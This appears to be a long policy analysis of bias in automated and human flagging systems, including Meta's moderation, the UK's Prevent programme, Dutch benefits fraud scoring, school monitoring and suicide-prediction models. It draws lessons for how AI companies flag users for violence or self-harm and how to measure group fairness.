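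Some of the causes were mundane. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic and none in Hebrew. It sent some Arabic posts to reviewers who didn't know the Palestinian dialect. A contractor's employee put the hashtag #AlAqsa on a blocklist while working from a US Treasury list that included the Al-Aqsa Martyrs' Brigades. Al-Aqsa is also the name of one of the holiest mosques in Islam, and the mosque was at the centre of that month's news.

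Another cause was Meta's policy on dangerous organisations, which draws on US terrorism lists that include Hamas. Because Hamas governed Gaza, people there were more likely than Israelis to mention a listed organisation when they talked about politics. BSR found no intentional bias at Meta but several instances of unintentional bias. Wrongful removals also left users with strikes on their accounts, which reduced how many people saw their later posts.

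Meta committed to ten of BSR's 21 recommendations and to parts of four more, said it would study the feasibility of six, and declined one. It also built a Hebrew classifier. But in October 2023, after Hamas attacked Israel, the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had lowered its threshold for hiding comments from the Palestinian territories. Meta normally hid a comment when its software was 80% certain that the comment was hostile, but for these comments, 25% was enough. A comment that scored 30% would have been hidden if someone in Gaza wrote it, but not if someone in Canada did. Meta set the threshold explicitly by place, so the difference didn't depend on a hidden proxy.

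The Oversight Board's March 2024 opinion *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as "Shaheed"* examined how Meta moderated the Arabic word "shaheed". The word is often translated as "martyr", but people also use it for someone who died in an accident or was killed as a bystander, and it has passed into other languages, including Urdu and Persian. Whenever it referred to someone on Meta's list of dangerous individuals, the company treated it as praise and removed the post. News reports and critical discussions could therefore break the rule just as tributes did. Meta told the Board that the word accounted for more removals under its rules than any other word or phrase.

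The Board asked Meta to end the blanket ban and remove such posts only if they broke another rule or came with a sign of violence, such as a picture of a weapon, a stated intention to use one or a reference to a listed attack. Meta tested this approach and adopted it in July 2024, saying that it still caught the most harmful posts. An AI company could likewise flag a user for a chat about a "martyr" only if the chat also breaks another rule or contains a sign of violence.

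### Who gets referred to Prevent

Prevent is the British government's programme for stopping people from becoming terrorists or supporting terrorism. The law requires schools, hospitals, councils and other public bodies to watch for people at risk of radicalisation. A teacher or nurse who is worried about someone reports them to the police. Specialist officers assess the case and may send it to a local panel, called Channel, which can offer help such as mentoring or religious guidance. Taking part is voluntary and a referral creates no criminal record, according to the Home Office's *Prevent Programme Factsheet* (2026).

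Prevent shows what happens when an institution looks for signs of rare future violence in what people say and passes the results to the police. It also publishes figures that no AI company does. But it offers little evidence about classifiers, because its flags usually come from people rather than software.

Prevent received 10,293 referrals concerning 9,957 people in the year to September 2025, 39% more than the year before. These are the newest figures, published in August 2026 and reported by Henrys in *Hundreds of children under 10 referred to Prevent*. Of the referrals, 2,103 concerned extreme right-wing views and 860 concerned Islamist extremism. No ideology was identified in 56% of cases.

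Most referrals to Prevent never reach a panel. Panels discussed 2,159 cases, just over one in five referrals, and took on 1,810, according to ASIS International's *UK Extremism Intervention Program Saw Record Referrals in 2025*. The Home Office's *Individuals referred to and supported through the Prevent Programme* (2025) counted 8,778 referrals in the year to March 2025, and 6,999 of them ended before a panel discussion. Officials directed 4,363 of these to other services, such as schools and doctors. The other 2,636, or 30% of all referrals, needed no further action.

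That 30% includes people who were already receiving help through Prevent and people who were too dangerous for it, so it isn't a count of false alarms. But many of those directed to a doctor or a school may never have posed a terrorist risk. Even a place on the programme doesn't confirm such a risk, because panels take on some cases to assess them further.

Police keep the record of a dismissed referral for six years after closing the case, according to *Lessons for Prevent* (Anderson, 2025), a review by the programme's interim independent commissioner. Anderson adds that taking part in Channel doesn't appear on criminal record checks and should not normally affect someone's education or career. Rights & Security International, a charity that wants the government to abolish Prevent, says the police can share the data with employers, schools and immigration authorities.

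### What the ethnicity figures can and can't show

The Home Office published ethnicity figures for the first time in November 2025. The newest figures cover only 52% of referrals because ethnicity is optional on the referral form. The table shows them alongside the 2021 census for England and Wales.

| Recorded ethnicity | Share of population | Referrals | Share of referrals | Taken on by Channel | Taken on per 100 referrals |
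|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 82% | 3,600 | 68% | 835 | 23 |
| Asian | 9% | 949 | 18% | 159 | 17 |
| Black | 4% | 401 | 8% | 59 | 15 |
| Other | 5% | 365 | 7% | 47 | 13 |

Asian and Black people had about 2.3 times as many recorded referrals per head as white people. This somewhat overstates the gap, because about half of all referrals concern under-18s, who are more ethnically diverse than adults. The missing half of the records could widen or narrow the gap. The comparison with the census is also rough, because the Home Office is still aligning its ethnic categories with official ones.

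Panels took on 23 of every 100 white people referred, but only 17 of every 100 Asian people and 15 of every 100 Black people (last column). This may be because teachers and others refer Asian and Black people on weaker grounds, or because officers and panels overlook real risks in these groups. Missing data could also distort the comparison, since officials recorded ethnicity for 61% of the cases that panels took on but only 52% of referrals.

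Religion is even harder to study. The referral form has a space for it, but Rights & Security International learned from government lawyers and freedom-of-information requests that the government doesn't systematically collect data on how Prevent affects religious groups. The charity instead pointed out that Islamist cases made up 13% of referrals in the year to March 2024, while Muslims were about 6.5% of the population. It acknowledged that the number of Islamist cases is not the number of Muslims referred. The share of Islamist cases has since fallen to 8%, but the large group with no identified ideology could include any number of Muslims.

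The most direct evidence on religion comes from hospitals. Medact's *False Positives*, a 2020 study by a health charity, found that health workers in a sample of NHS trusts referred Muslims eight times as often as non-Muslims, and Asians four times as often as non-Asians. According to underlying figures in VICE's *NHS Staff Are More Likely to Refer Asians and Muslims*, 43% of the people referred in 2017–18 were Muslim and the religion of another 32% was unknown. Even if none of that 32% were Muslim, 43% is far above the Muslim share of the national population. The comparison that matters is with the Muslim share in the areas those trusts served, where the gap may be smaller.

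A gap in referrals doesn't by itself show prejudice, so the charities also look at how people decide whom to refer. Rights & Security International objects to official training that tells staff to follow their "gut feelings", and to warning signs such as a changed appearance or a growing interest in religion. A teacher is more likely to notice a new headscarf or daily prayers than a Christian pupil's new habit of reading the Bible at home. Amnesty International concluded in a 2023 report on Prevent that Islamophobic stereotypes play a major role in referrals, according to Arab News' *Islamophobia plays 'major role' in referrals to UK anti-extremism program* (2023).

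### The opposite complaint

Shawcross, whom the government had appointed to review Prevent, argued in *Independent Review of Prevent* (2023) that the programme paid too little attention to Islamist extremism. At the time, 80% of live counter-terrorism police investigations were Islamist and 10% were extreme right-wing, but only 22% of Prevent referrals in 2020–21 concerned Islamism. He described a "double standard" in which Prevent defined right-wing extremism so broadly that it sometimes included mainstream commentary, while its definition of Islamism centred on banned organisations. He rejected the accusation that Prevent unfairly targets Muslims.

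The government agreed with much of this. *The Response to the Independent Review of Prevent* called Islamist terrorism "severely under-represented" in the programme. Times Higher Education's *University referrals to Prevent 'strikingly low', says review* reported that many groups had boycotted the review because of Shawcross's earlier views on Islam, and that Amnesty called the review "deeply prejudiced".

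Critics compare referrals with the Muslim share of the population, which would be fair if risk were equal across groups. Shawcross compared them with police investigations, which come closer to measuring risk but also depend on where the police choose to look. An investigation usually concerns someone much further into extremism than a 13-year-old whose teacher is worried, so the two sets of cases may not have the same mix.

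Both complaints could also be true. Suppose a town has 10,000 Muslims and 90,000 other people, with ten would-be attackers in each group. Teachers and nurses refer 100 harmless Muslims and 180 harmless non-Muslims, along with two of the Muslim would-be attackers and five of the others. A harmless Muslim is then five times as likely to be referred as a harmless neighbour, while a dangerous Muslim is less than half as likely to be referred as a dangerous neighbour. This would happen if staff reacted to beards and prayers instead of signs of violence. Referring more Muslims on the same grounds would sweep in more harmless people and catch few additional attackers.

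The figures on who enters Channel don't settle the dispute either. In the year to March 2025, panels took on 34% of right-wing referrals and 26% of Islamist ones. A critic could attribute the gap to weaker evidence behind the Islamist referrals, while Shawcross could attribute it to panels applying the narrow definition he complained about.

### What changed after a missed attacker

In July 2024, a 17-year-old murdered three girls at a dance class in Southport. His school had referred him to Prevent three times, and police had closed the case each time without sending it to a panel. The failure created pressure to catch more people, as happened with OpenAI after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. In the first three months of 2025, when the case was in court, referrals rose 70% from the previous three months, to 3,287.

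The extra referrals don't seem to have fallen mainly on Muslims. In the year to September 2025, right-wing referrals rose by 42% while Islamist ones fell by 9%. The Home Office thinks the right-wing rise probably reflects the changing threat. So lowering the threshold for referral doesn't necessarily widen the gap between groups, at least when the attacker in the news had no clear ideology. After an attack by an Islamist, teachers might look for different signs.

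The National Audit Office's *Reducing Radicalisation* (November 2026) found that, with the larger volume, the 159 panels were discussing more borderline cases, which raised the risk of inconsistent decisions between areas. It recommended a single view of where the threshold for a case should be. Without one, two teenagers who said the same thing could get different results because they live in different towns, and ethnic groups aren't spread evenly between towns.

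### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance towards childcare. It used a model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, and one input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International described the process in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). An official examined each high-scoring application but received no explanation of the score, and so had little chance of noticing that nationality had contributed to it.

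The tax authority treated small mistakes as grounds for reclaiming everything it had paid a family. A missing signature or an unpaid part of the parent's own contribution could lead to a demand for tens of thousands of euros. The authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and many fell into debt or lost their homes.

Investigators established the discrimination by examining the model's inputs, not by comparing how often it flagged each group. The Dutch Data Protection Authority reported in 2020 that the tax authority had used nationality unlawfully. The tax authority didn't need nationality to predict fraud, though it had some reason to check an applicant's status, because parents without Dutch nationality qualify only if they live in the country lawfully. Officials also used nationality outside the model, searching for all applicants with Ghanaian nationality after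 some were suspected of fraud.

It remains unclear how many families came under suspicion because of the nationality input alone. The harsh repayment rules, manual investigations of whole childcare agencies and the model all contributed to the scandal, and a parent could be affected by more than one of them. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021 and set up a compensation scheme. In December 2021 the Data Protection Authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million. The tax authority has dropped nationality from its scoring.

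An AI company has less reason to use nationality directly, but it could repeat the error by using login country or card issuer. It could also repeat the mistake of showing reviewers a high score without the reasons for it.

### Software that reads pupils' writing

Many American schools pay companies such as Gaggle and GoGuardian to monitor what pupils write or look up on school accounts and devices. The software flags possible signs of self-harm, violence and bullying. Depending on the product, company staff may check a flag before the school sees it, and in urgent cases the school or the company may contact the police.

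An Associated Press investigation in August 2025 described a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee whose friends had teased her about her tan and called her Mexican. When one of them asked about her plans for Thursday, she joked about killing Mexicans. Gaggle's monitoring software flagged the message, and police arrested her that morning. She spent the night in a cell. Gaggle's chief executive said that the school had not used the system as intended and should have treated the incident as a chance to teach her, not as a police matter.

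In Lawrence, Kansas, Gaggle's software flagged nearly 1,200 incidents in ten months, and school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nothing of concern. Homework set off more than 200 of these false alarms. The software's precision was therefore a little over a third, but these figures don't measure how many risks it missed.

Evidence on ethnicity is thin. In autumn 2021, the US senators Elizabeth Warren and Ed Markey wrote to four companies, including Gaggle and GoGuardian, to ask about their products. In March 2022 the senators reported that none had checked whether its flags fell disproportionately on particular groups. In surveys for *Hidden Harms* (2022), by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, 44% of teachers whose schools used monitoring knew of at least one pupil whom the police had contacted because of a flag. Among LGBTQ pupils, 29% said that monitoring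 had exposed their sexuality or gender identity, or that of someone they knew.

Surveys of this kind can't establish a flag rate, because many pupils may be describing the same incident. They did identify a cause of unequal flags that is separate from how a classifier processes text. Black, Hispanic and poorer pupils rely more on school devices, so the software monitors more of what they write, while pupils with their own laptops can write the same things unmonitored.

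Gaggle used to include words such as "gay" and "lesbian" in its searches, arguing that LGBTQ pupils face more bullying and a higher risk of suicide. It removed them after criticism, the education news site The 74 reported in January 2023. The company's reason was protective, but an adult would still have read a pupil's message about her girlfriend.

### How closely these cases resemble an AI company's flags

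| System | Who raises the flag | Who else can see the evidence | What a mistaken flag can cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram account rules | Software | Followers, or anyone if the account is public | The account |
| Meta's Arabic and Hebrew enforcement | Software, users and reviewers | Readers of the post | The post, and a smaller audience later |
| Prevent | Teachers, police, health workers and others | Often people who know the person | A police assessment and a record kept for six years |
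| Dutch childcare benefits | Software, then officials | Usually only the family and the authorities | Repayment of years of benefits |
| School monitoring | Software, then staff | Sometimes a friend who received the message | Discipline, exposure or arrest |
| AI company's flags | Software, then reviewers | Usually nobody but the user | The account, or a referral to the police |

School monitoring is the closest match to AI companies' flagging. It looks for signs of self-harm and violence in writing that pupils didn't expect a stranger to see, and it can lead to a call to the police. Schools know their pupils, though, so a head teacher can ask the girl in Tennessee what she meant or speak to the friends who got the message. An OpenAI or Anthropic reviewer has the conversation and the account history, but usually can't ask anyone what the user meant.

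The Instagram study is the most relevant to account bans, because it measured what would happen to users rather than to single texts. The 1.5 ratio can't be applied to a chatbot, since people write differently to an audience than to a machine and the companies use different software. Meta's enforcement in May 2021 is more useful as a list of problems to check for, such as missing classifiers, reviewers who don't know the dialect and blocklists copied from elsewhere. The Dutch case is the least similar in subject but applies to misuse flags that use account details. Prevent applies mainly to referrals, where an AI company's reviewer takes the place of the teacher.

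Outsiders can check much less when a company flags private chats than they could in these earlier cases. Facebook posts had readers, so the company's researchers could compare what the software removed with what readers reported. Thousands of Palestinians were looking for the same hashtag at once, so they discovered that it had vanished. Medact could use freedom-of-information law to get referral figures from hospitals, but such laws generally don't apply to private companies. If an AI company bans a woman after she types a prayer in Arabic, no other user has seen the message, and she has no way to learn whether the company banned other people who typed the same prayer.

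## How self-harm flags fail different groups

Unlike in most of the earlier cases, users at risk of self-harm can also be harmed when the system fails to flag them. A user who is thinking about suicide may get no help if the system misses them, while a user flagged by mistake may only see a helpline number they didn't need. A mistaken flag is more harmful if it brings police to the user's door.

A company therefore shouldn't aim only to flag every group at the same rate, because its system could still miss a larger share of the people at risk in one group than in another. Suppose two groups have 10,000 users each, with 100 people at risk in the first and 50 in the second. The system flags 200 people in each group, including 80 who are at risk in the first and 10 in the second. The flag rate is 2% in both groups, but the detection rate, the share of people at risk whom the system flags, is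 80% in the first and 20% in the second.

### Suicide prediction from medical records

The clearest evidence of such a gap comes from American health care. Coley, Johnson and colleagues (2021) used records of almost 14 million outpatient mental health visits by 1.4 million patients in seven health systems. They built two models to predict whether a patient would die by suicide within 90 days of a visit. One used logistic regression, a standard statistical method, and the other used a random forest, a machine learning method. Both drew on diagnoses, prescriptions, past visits and answers to a depression questionnaire. The team trained the models on half the patients and tested them on the rest.

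The table gives the detection rate when the models flagged the riskiest 10% of visits, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Recorded race | Visits followed by suicide, per 10,000 | Detection rate, logistic regression | Detection rate, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 2.65 | 62% (59–65%) | 53% (50–56%) |
| Not recorded | 5.71 | 28% (21–35%) | 29% (23–37%) |
| Black | 0.56 | 10% (0–23%) | 7% (0–17%) |

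Flagging a tenth of all visits at random would catch about 10% of the cases in every group, so the models were no better than chance at finding Black patients who later died by suicide. The exact figure is uncertain because only 65 visits by Black patients in the whole dataset preceded a suicide, and the test half would have contained about half of those. But even the top of the range for Black patients is far below the bottom of the range for white patients.

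The models also did badly for American Indian and Alaska Native patients. Logistic regression ranked a visit that preceded a suicide above one that didn't 60% of the time for these patients and 83% of the time for white patients. Random guessing would do so 50% of the time.

Patients with no recorded race had the highest suicide rate of any group, and the models failed to flag most of those who died. An analyst who dropped patients with missing data, as analysts often do, would not have seen this. AI companies generally don't know their users' ethnicity, so they could easily make the same mistake.

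Kaiser Permanente's *Study examines racial inequity in suicide prediction models* (2021), from the institute where Coley works, suggests three causes of the inequity. Black and Native patients have a harder time getting mental health care, so their records contain fewer warning signs. When they do get care, clinicians are less likely to diagnose and treat them. And officials may record their suicides as accidents. The review *Application of Natural Language Processing (NLP) in Detecting and Preventing Suicide Ideation* describes research on death records from 37 US states that supports the last point. Software became significantly better at identifying Black people's suicides when the researchers trained it on descriptions of Black people's deaths. If the records are wrong, developers train and test their models on wrong answers.

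The low recorded suicide rate for Black patients may also be out of date. Coley's data ended in 2017. *Racial and ethnic differences in suicidal behavior and mental health service use* (Bommersbach, Rosenheck and Rhee, 2023) notes that suicide rates have recently fallen among white Americans and risen among Black and Hispanic Americans.

Kaiser Permanente's clinics in Washington state use a different model, which predicts suicide attempts, and an audit found no racial or ethnic disparity in its performance. In *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors*, a study of similar records, a suicide attempt followed 0.65% of mental health visits within 90 days and a suicide death followed 0.023%. A model of attempts therefore has about 28 times as many cases to learn from as a model of deaths, which may help most with small groups.

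That can't be the whole answer, because *Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction* also studied attempts and found lower detection rates for Black and Hispanic patients, sometimes zero for Black patients. But one of its test groups had only one Black patient who had attempted suicide, so the detection rate for Black patients in that group could only be 0% or 100%.

A chatbot company doesn't have prescriptions or diagnoses, so these percentages don't apply to it. But it would face the same underlying problems: a rare outcome, few confirmed cases from small groups, and unreliable information about what happened to people afterwards.

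### Signs of depression in what people write

Chatbots work from text, and the signs of depression in text may differ by race. *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* (Rai, Stade and colleagues, 2024) compared the Facebook posts of 434 Black and 434 white Americans of similar age and gender, who had all filled in a standard depression questionnaire. Frequent use of "I", "me" and "my" is one of the best-established signs of depression, but it was linked to worse depression only among the white participants. The same was true of five topics, including self-criticism and feeling like an outsider.

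The team then trained models to predict depression scores from the posts. Predictions from a model trained on white participants' posts had a modest correlation of 0.39 with other white participants' scores and a nearly useless correlation of 0.13 with Black participants' scores. A model trained on Black participants' posts did no better for Black participants, at 0.13, and reached 0.20 for white participants. Adding dialect examples almost closed the gap in Kim and colleagues' image filter, but here the model seems to have had little to learn from.

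One explanation Rai and colleagues offer is that depression may not show in Black people's language. De Freitas (2024), in *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, objects that Facebook posts are public, and people who expect prejudice might express distress only in private settings, such as a chatbot conversation. He adds that newer language models were trained on far more text than the ones Rai's team used and might detect signs the older models missed. Both points are plausible, so it is risky to apply the Facebook result to ChatGPT, but neither side had private chats to test them on.

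A model may also detect strong emotion but misidentify it. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) compared emotion-detection models' labels with the judgements of African American raters fluent in African American English. The models wrongly detected anger more than twice as often in tweets that used the dialect heavily as in tweets in general American English. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), all 19 models tested rated text in the dialect as angrier, though the difference was statistically significant in only nine.

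Mistaking despair for rage could do more harm than missing it. OpenAI's stated ground for calling the police is harm to others, so if its software classified a despairing message as rage, the user might not be shown a helpline, and the message might go to the reviewers who look for attackers. No one has documented this happening to a real message.

### Recent tests on chatbots

When users state their identity, chatbots now seem to recognise suicide risk about equally well across groups. In *CompAIssionate Other*, Goel, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) added a sentence such as "I'm Muslim" or "I'm White" to the start of 1,307 English posts about suicide, self-harm or distress. Each of the six models they tested recognised suicide risk and provided crisis resources at rates that differed by less than two percentage points between marginalised and majority identities. Recognition varied far more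 between models. Phi-4-mini, a small model, recognised the risk in 50% of its responses, while Gemini-3.8-Flash did so in 96–98%.

The models' explanations for users' distress differed more between groups. One person wrote about surgery, rent and a relationship. With "I'm White" added at the start, a model's reply mentioned "financial worries", but with "I'm an immigrant" it mentioned "your immigration status" instead. Gemini blamed distress on immigrant status in 14% of its responses on one dataset and 34% on the other. No model blamed distress on being Muslim in more than 1.6% of responses. Immigrants were also among the least likely to get a resource meant for their group. Fewer than 3% of responses to them included one, compared with 15–28% for LGBTQ users.

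Instructions written with a clinician cut the unsupported explanations to below 1% on average and raised the rate of providing crisis resources to at least 93%. But only the added sentence changed between versions, so the results don't cover people who express distress in a dialect or through an unfamiliar idiom.

*Large Language Models for Mental Health* (Raihan, Puspo and colleagues, 2026) tested models on datasets in six languages other than English. The F1 score it used combines precision and detection rate and has a maximum of 1. For suicidal thinking, GPT-4 omni scored 0.94 in Portuguese, 0.91 in Thai, 0.89 in Arabic and 0.84 in Spanish when it reasoned step by step. Ministral, a small open model, never scored above 0.31 in Spanish. The datasets differ in difficulty, so the scores can't rank the languages, and all these models are now old. The results still show that a developer who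 builds a support app on a cheap model may leave Spanish speakers with very little protection.

*Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Its models, trained on transcripts of calls in Levantine Arabic, separated high-risk calls from the rest well, and the best English model, working from a translation, found 88.9% of the high-risk calls. The helpline's operators ask callers structured questions about suicide, which probably makes the transcripts easier to classify than an unstructured chat. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) found in *IndicSafe* that models gave the same safety judgement on a prompt in all 12 Indian languages only 12.8% of the time, but their prompts covered many kinds of harm besides suicide.

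Much of the remaining research draws on a narrower range of people. *Between Help and Harm* (2025), a large test of how chatbots handle mental health crises, covered only adults writing in English.

### Distress in religious or unfamiliar terms

Even in English, language models cope with explicit suicidal content but struggle when the writer only implies it, according to *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?* (2025). Hanson, in *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, describes a test in which someone told a chatbot they had been wondering about death lately, but not about how or when it would happen. The chatbot treated the message as philosophical and offered no crisis resources. Any group that tends to express despair indirectly will suffer more from this weakness.

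Some people describe depression through physical symptoms. A Nigerian might write "my head dey heavy" or "i no get ginger for body", and *Finetuning Large Language Models for Automated Depression Screening in Nigerian Pidgin English* (2026) warns that general-purpose models may miss the fatigue or low mood behind such phrases. A model that took "my head dey heavy" literally might suggest a painkiller. *Somatic in the East, Psychological in the West?* (2025) tested models on how symptoms of depression vary between cultures. The models mostly gave the same ranking of symptoms whichever culture the prompt described. Prompts in the local language helped somewhat, so models may do worst with migrants who write in English.

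Religious language is even harder to classify, because a sentence like "I'm ready for God to take me" may express ordinary faith or a wish to die. *Understanding Depressive Symptoms and Psychosocial Stressors on Twitter* cites earlier research in which people about to become depressed wrote more about religion. But *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the industry body Partnership on AI, lists religious belief among the things that protect people from suicide. A classifier trained on the Twitter data might raise a believer's risk score for praying, while one built around protective factors might lower the score of a believer in serious danger.

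Most religious phrases should probably carry no weight in a self-harm flag. *Understanding the Sociocultural Dimensions of Mental Health Discourse in Arabic-Language X Communities* (2026) found that most of the religious language in Arabic posts about mental illness was everyday expression. A smaller part may have reflected coping, and only a limited part gave a religious cause for the illness.

In a third kind of case, a belief is both spiritual and dangerous, such as a conviction that self-harm serves a divine purpose. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani et al., 2026) simulated 4,200 conversations with 30 invented users, each with and without a delusion about AI or a spiritual mission. The models detected distress about equally often in both versions, but they directed users to help up to 4.5 times less often when users framed their distress as part of the delusion. The three weakest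 open models endorsed the delusion at least partly in more than half of their replies, compared with fewer than 5% for GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

This result concerns delusions, which most believers don't have. *YAQIN* (2026), which proposes a mental health tool for Muslim women in Britain, notes that Muslim clients often see distress as having a divine purpose. If a company responded to Aquilina's findings by treating talk of God's plan as a symptom, it would start flagging devout people who are coping normally.

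### When help arrives with the police

The worst outcome of a mistaken self-harm flag is a forced "rescue". The main US crisis line, 988, is a network of more than 200 centres. In *The Problem with 988*, Leigh, Latty and colleagues report that these centres must send emergency responders to callers they judge to be at imminent risk, even without the caller's consent. The responders are often police. Their report, based on 210 survey responses and 26 interviews, describes violence, forced hospital stays and lasting psychological harm, and argues that Black and brown people, LGBTQ people, disabled people and poor people face the greatest danger.

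The paper argues for ending all interventions without consent, and a survey of this kind can't show how common the harm is. The network could, but the only figure it publishes is that fewer than 2% of calls involve emergency services, including visits callers agreed to. The network received more than 10 million calls, texts and chats in two years, so even a 1% rate across all of them would mean more than 100,000 interventions. The published figure doesn't show how many interventions were unwanted or whether Black callers received more of them.

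Saltz and Leibowicz heard from people with experience of suicide, and others in the field, that emergency rescues are especially fraught for minorities at higher risk of police violence. Some people avoid helplines or hide how bad things are because they fear being locked up. If one group has more reason to fear this, its members will disclose less, and a detector that relies on what people disclose will miss more of them.

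The case for intervening is still strong. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of nearly 50 years of research in which treatments that addressed suicide directly were consistently more effective than those that avoided it. Direct treatment has reduced attempts and deaths, and asking people about suicide doesn't put the idea in their heads. In the paper's own experiment, 43 therapists and trainees played clients talking to OLMo-2-32b, an open model. As the clients' risk factors accumulated, the chatbot became less likely to invite them to keep talking.

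That evidence supports talking to people, but it doesn't show that police visits save lives. The argument for sending someone is that a helpline number may come too late for a person who has already begun an attempt. This argument is much weaker for someone who has described months of hopelessness and no immediate plan.

As of February 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no AI company that sent self-harm cases to the police or connected users directly to human support. But a chatbot that displays the number for 988 can still indirectly lead to a police visit, because 988 may call the police. A flag that looks harmless in the company's records may therefore be less harmless for a user who calls the number.

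### Acting on a weak prediction

Some critics doubt that anyone should act on these predictions. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, co-founder of the first suicide prevention centre, who said that of every hundred people at high risk, only three or four would die by suicide over the next couple of years. Suicide follows 0.023% of mental health visits within 90 days, so a model that flagged a tenth of visits and caught every death would still be wrong about 434 of every 435 visits it flagged. Hanson knows of no validated method of predicting suicide at scale outside clinical settings, though nearly a dozen US states now require certain chatbots to detect suicidal thinking.

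The objection holds against hospitalising people or sending officers because of a score, but it is much weaker against offering help. To offer help, a chatbot doesn't have to predict a death. It only has to recognise that someone may be in distress now, and distress is far more common than suicide. An offer that takes little effort to make and is easy to ignore can also be worthwhile when most of the people who receive it don't need it.

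Let *p* be the chance that a flagged user is at risk, *B* the benefit of the response to someone who is at risk, and *C* its harm to someone who isn't. The response does more good than harm on average if *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently if *p* is greater than *C*/(*B* + *C*).

Applying the same standard of evidence for calling the police to every user can still treat groups unequally. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a helpline message has a benefit of 50 if the user is at risk and a harm of 1 if they are not. It is worth sending if there is at least a 2% chance that the user is at risk. For a police visit with a benefit of 1,000 and a harm of 200, the chance has to be at least 17%. If officers are more likely to hurt members of one group, so that the harm is 500, the chance has to be at least 33% for that group.

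Real filters fall between these levels. Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, tested a crisis filter made by Verily, the health company most of them work for. If 2% of messages came from people in crisis, the filter's precision would be 72% on Verily's own simulated messages. On a second dataset, it caught 98% of crisis messages and wrongly flagged 14% of the others. With the same 2% of messages coming from people in crisis, its precision there would be about 12%, enough for the helpline message in the example but not for the police visit. All the messages were in English, so precision could be even lower for other groups of users.

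Even a helpline message has drawbacks if it replaces the conversation. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that ending a chat and displaying a number may not be adequate support by clinical standards. They cite research in which a "warm handoff", where one professional introduces the patient to the next, worked significantly better than an electronic referral for teenagers with depression and anxiety. The number may also be wrong. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* describes a test of 29 chatbots in which most offered emergency resources but often got the details wrong.

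| Response | Cost of missing someone at risk | Cost of a mistaken flag | Error that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis resources in the chat | The user may not learn where to get help | An unneeded message, or a useful conversation cut short | A missed user, provided the chat can continue |
| Offer of contact with a trained person | The user loses a direct route to care | An offer to decline, or private details shared with a stranger | A missed user, provided contact is voluntary and doesn't lead to the police without consent |
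| Alert to a trusted contact | Nobody close to the user knows | Someone learns private information, perhaps about sexuality or loss of faith | A missed user if the contact is safe; a mistaken flag if the contact may punish or reject them |
| Emergency services | The user may die | A police visit, with possible violence or a forced hospital stay | A missed user if an attempt is under way; otherwise a mistaken flag, especially for groups at greater risk from the police |

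## How to tell a biased flag from a real difference in risk

To weigh missed users against mistaken flags, a company has to know how often each happens in each group, and it can't learn that from a count of flags. If a company flags one group twice as often as another, its software may be wrongly flagging harmless members of that group, or a larger share of the group may pose a risk, or both.

### The measures

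A hypothetical chatbot company has 9 million users in group A and 1 million in group B. In both groups, 1 user in 100,000 is planning an attack, or 90 people in group A and 10 in group B. The company's software flags 80% of them. It also mistakenly flags 0.01% of the harmless users in group A and 0.02% of those in group B.

| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | flagged users ÷ all users | 972 ÷ 9,000,000 = 0.0108% | 208 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.0208% |
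| False positive rate | harmless users flagged ÷ all harmless users | 900 ÷ 8,999,910 = 0.01% | 200 ÷ 999,990 = 0.02% |
| Detection rate | dangerous users flagged ÷ all dangerous users | 72 ÷ 90 = 80% | 8 ÷ 10 = 80% |
| Precision | dangerous users flagged ÷ all flagged users | 72 ÷ 972 = 7.4% | 8 ÷ 208 = 3.8% |

The flag-rate ratio is group B's flag rate divided by group A's, or about 1.9.

A fifth measure, calibration, applies to the scores behind the flags. A score is calibrated if people who receive it are equally likely to be dangerous whichever group they belong to. In symbols, P(dangerous | score = *s*, group A) = P(dangerous | score = *s*, group B) for every score *s*. If one in ten people who score 90 is dangerous in group A but only one in twenty in group B, the score overstates the risk in group B relative to group A.

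Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is nearly useless for rare risks. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report on the accuracy of their automated moderation. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) built a simple keyword filter that classified nearly 95% of comments correctly but caught only 33% of the toxic ones. In the example, the software makes 1,120 mistakes in judging ten million people, so it is 99.989% accurate. Software that flagged nobody would make only 100 mistakes and be 99.999% accurate.

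The false positive rate can mislead too. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) points out that the rate falls when a group gains harmless members, even if the number of mistakes stays the same. If the company counted another million dormant accounts as part of group B, that group's false positive rate would drop to 0.01% and match group A's, even though the software still flagged the same 200 harmless people. A company should therefore count only active users. It should also compare flags per conversation, since someone who chats every day gives the software more chances to make a mistake.

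### Three explanations for 208 flags

In practice, the company would know only that it had flagged 972 people in group A and 208 in group B. Suppose the software wrongly flags 0.01% of harmless people in each group. Then about 100 of group B's flags are mistakes and 108 are correct. If the software detects 80% of dangerous people, group B contains 135 of them, and they are 13.5 times as common there as in group A.

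A mixture of the two explanations would produce the same count.

| Explanation for group B's 208 flags | Dangerous people per 100,000 | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software misreads harmless people | 1 | 0.020% | 3.8% |
| The group contains more dangerous people | 13.5 | 0.010% | 52% |
| Some of both | 2 | 0.019% | 7.7% |

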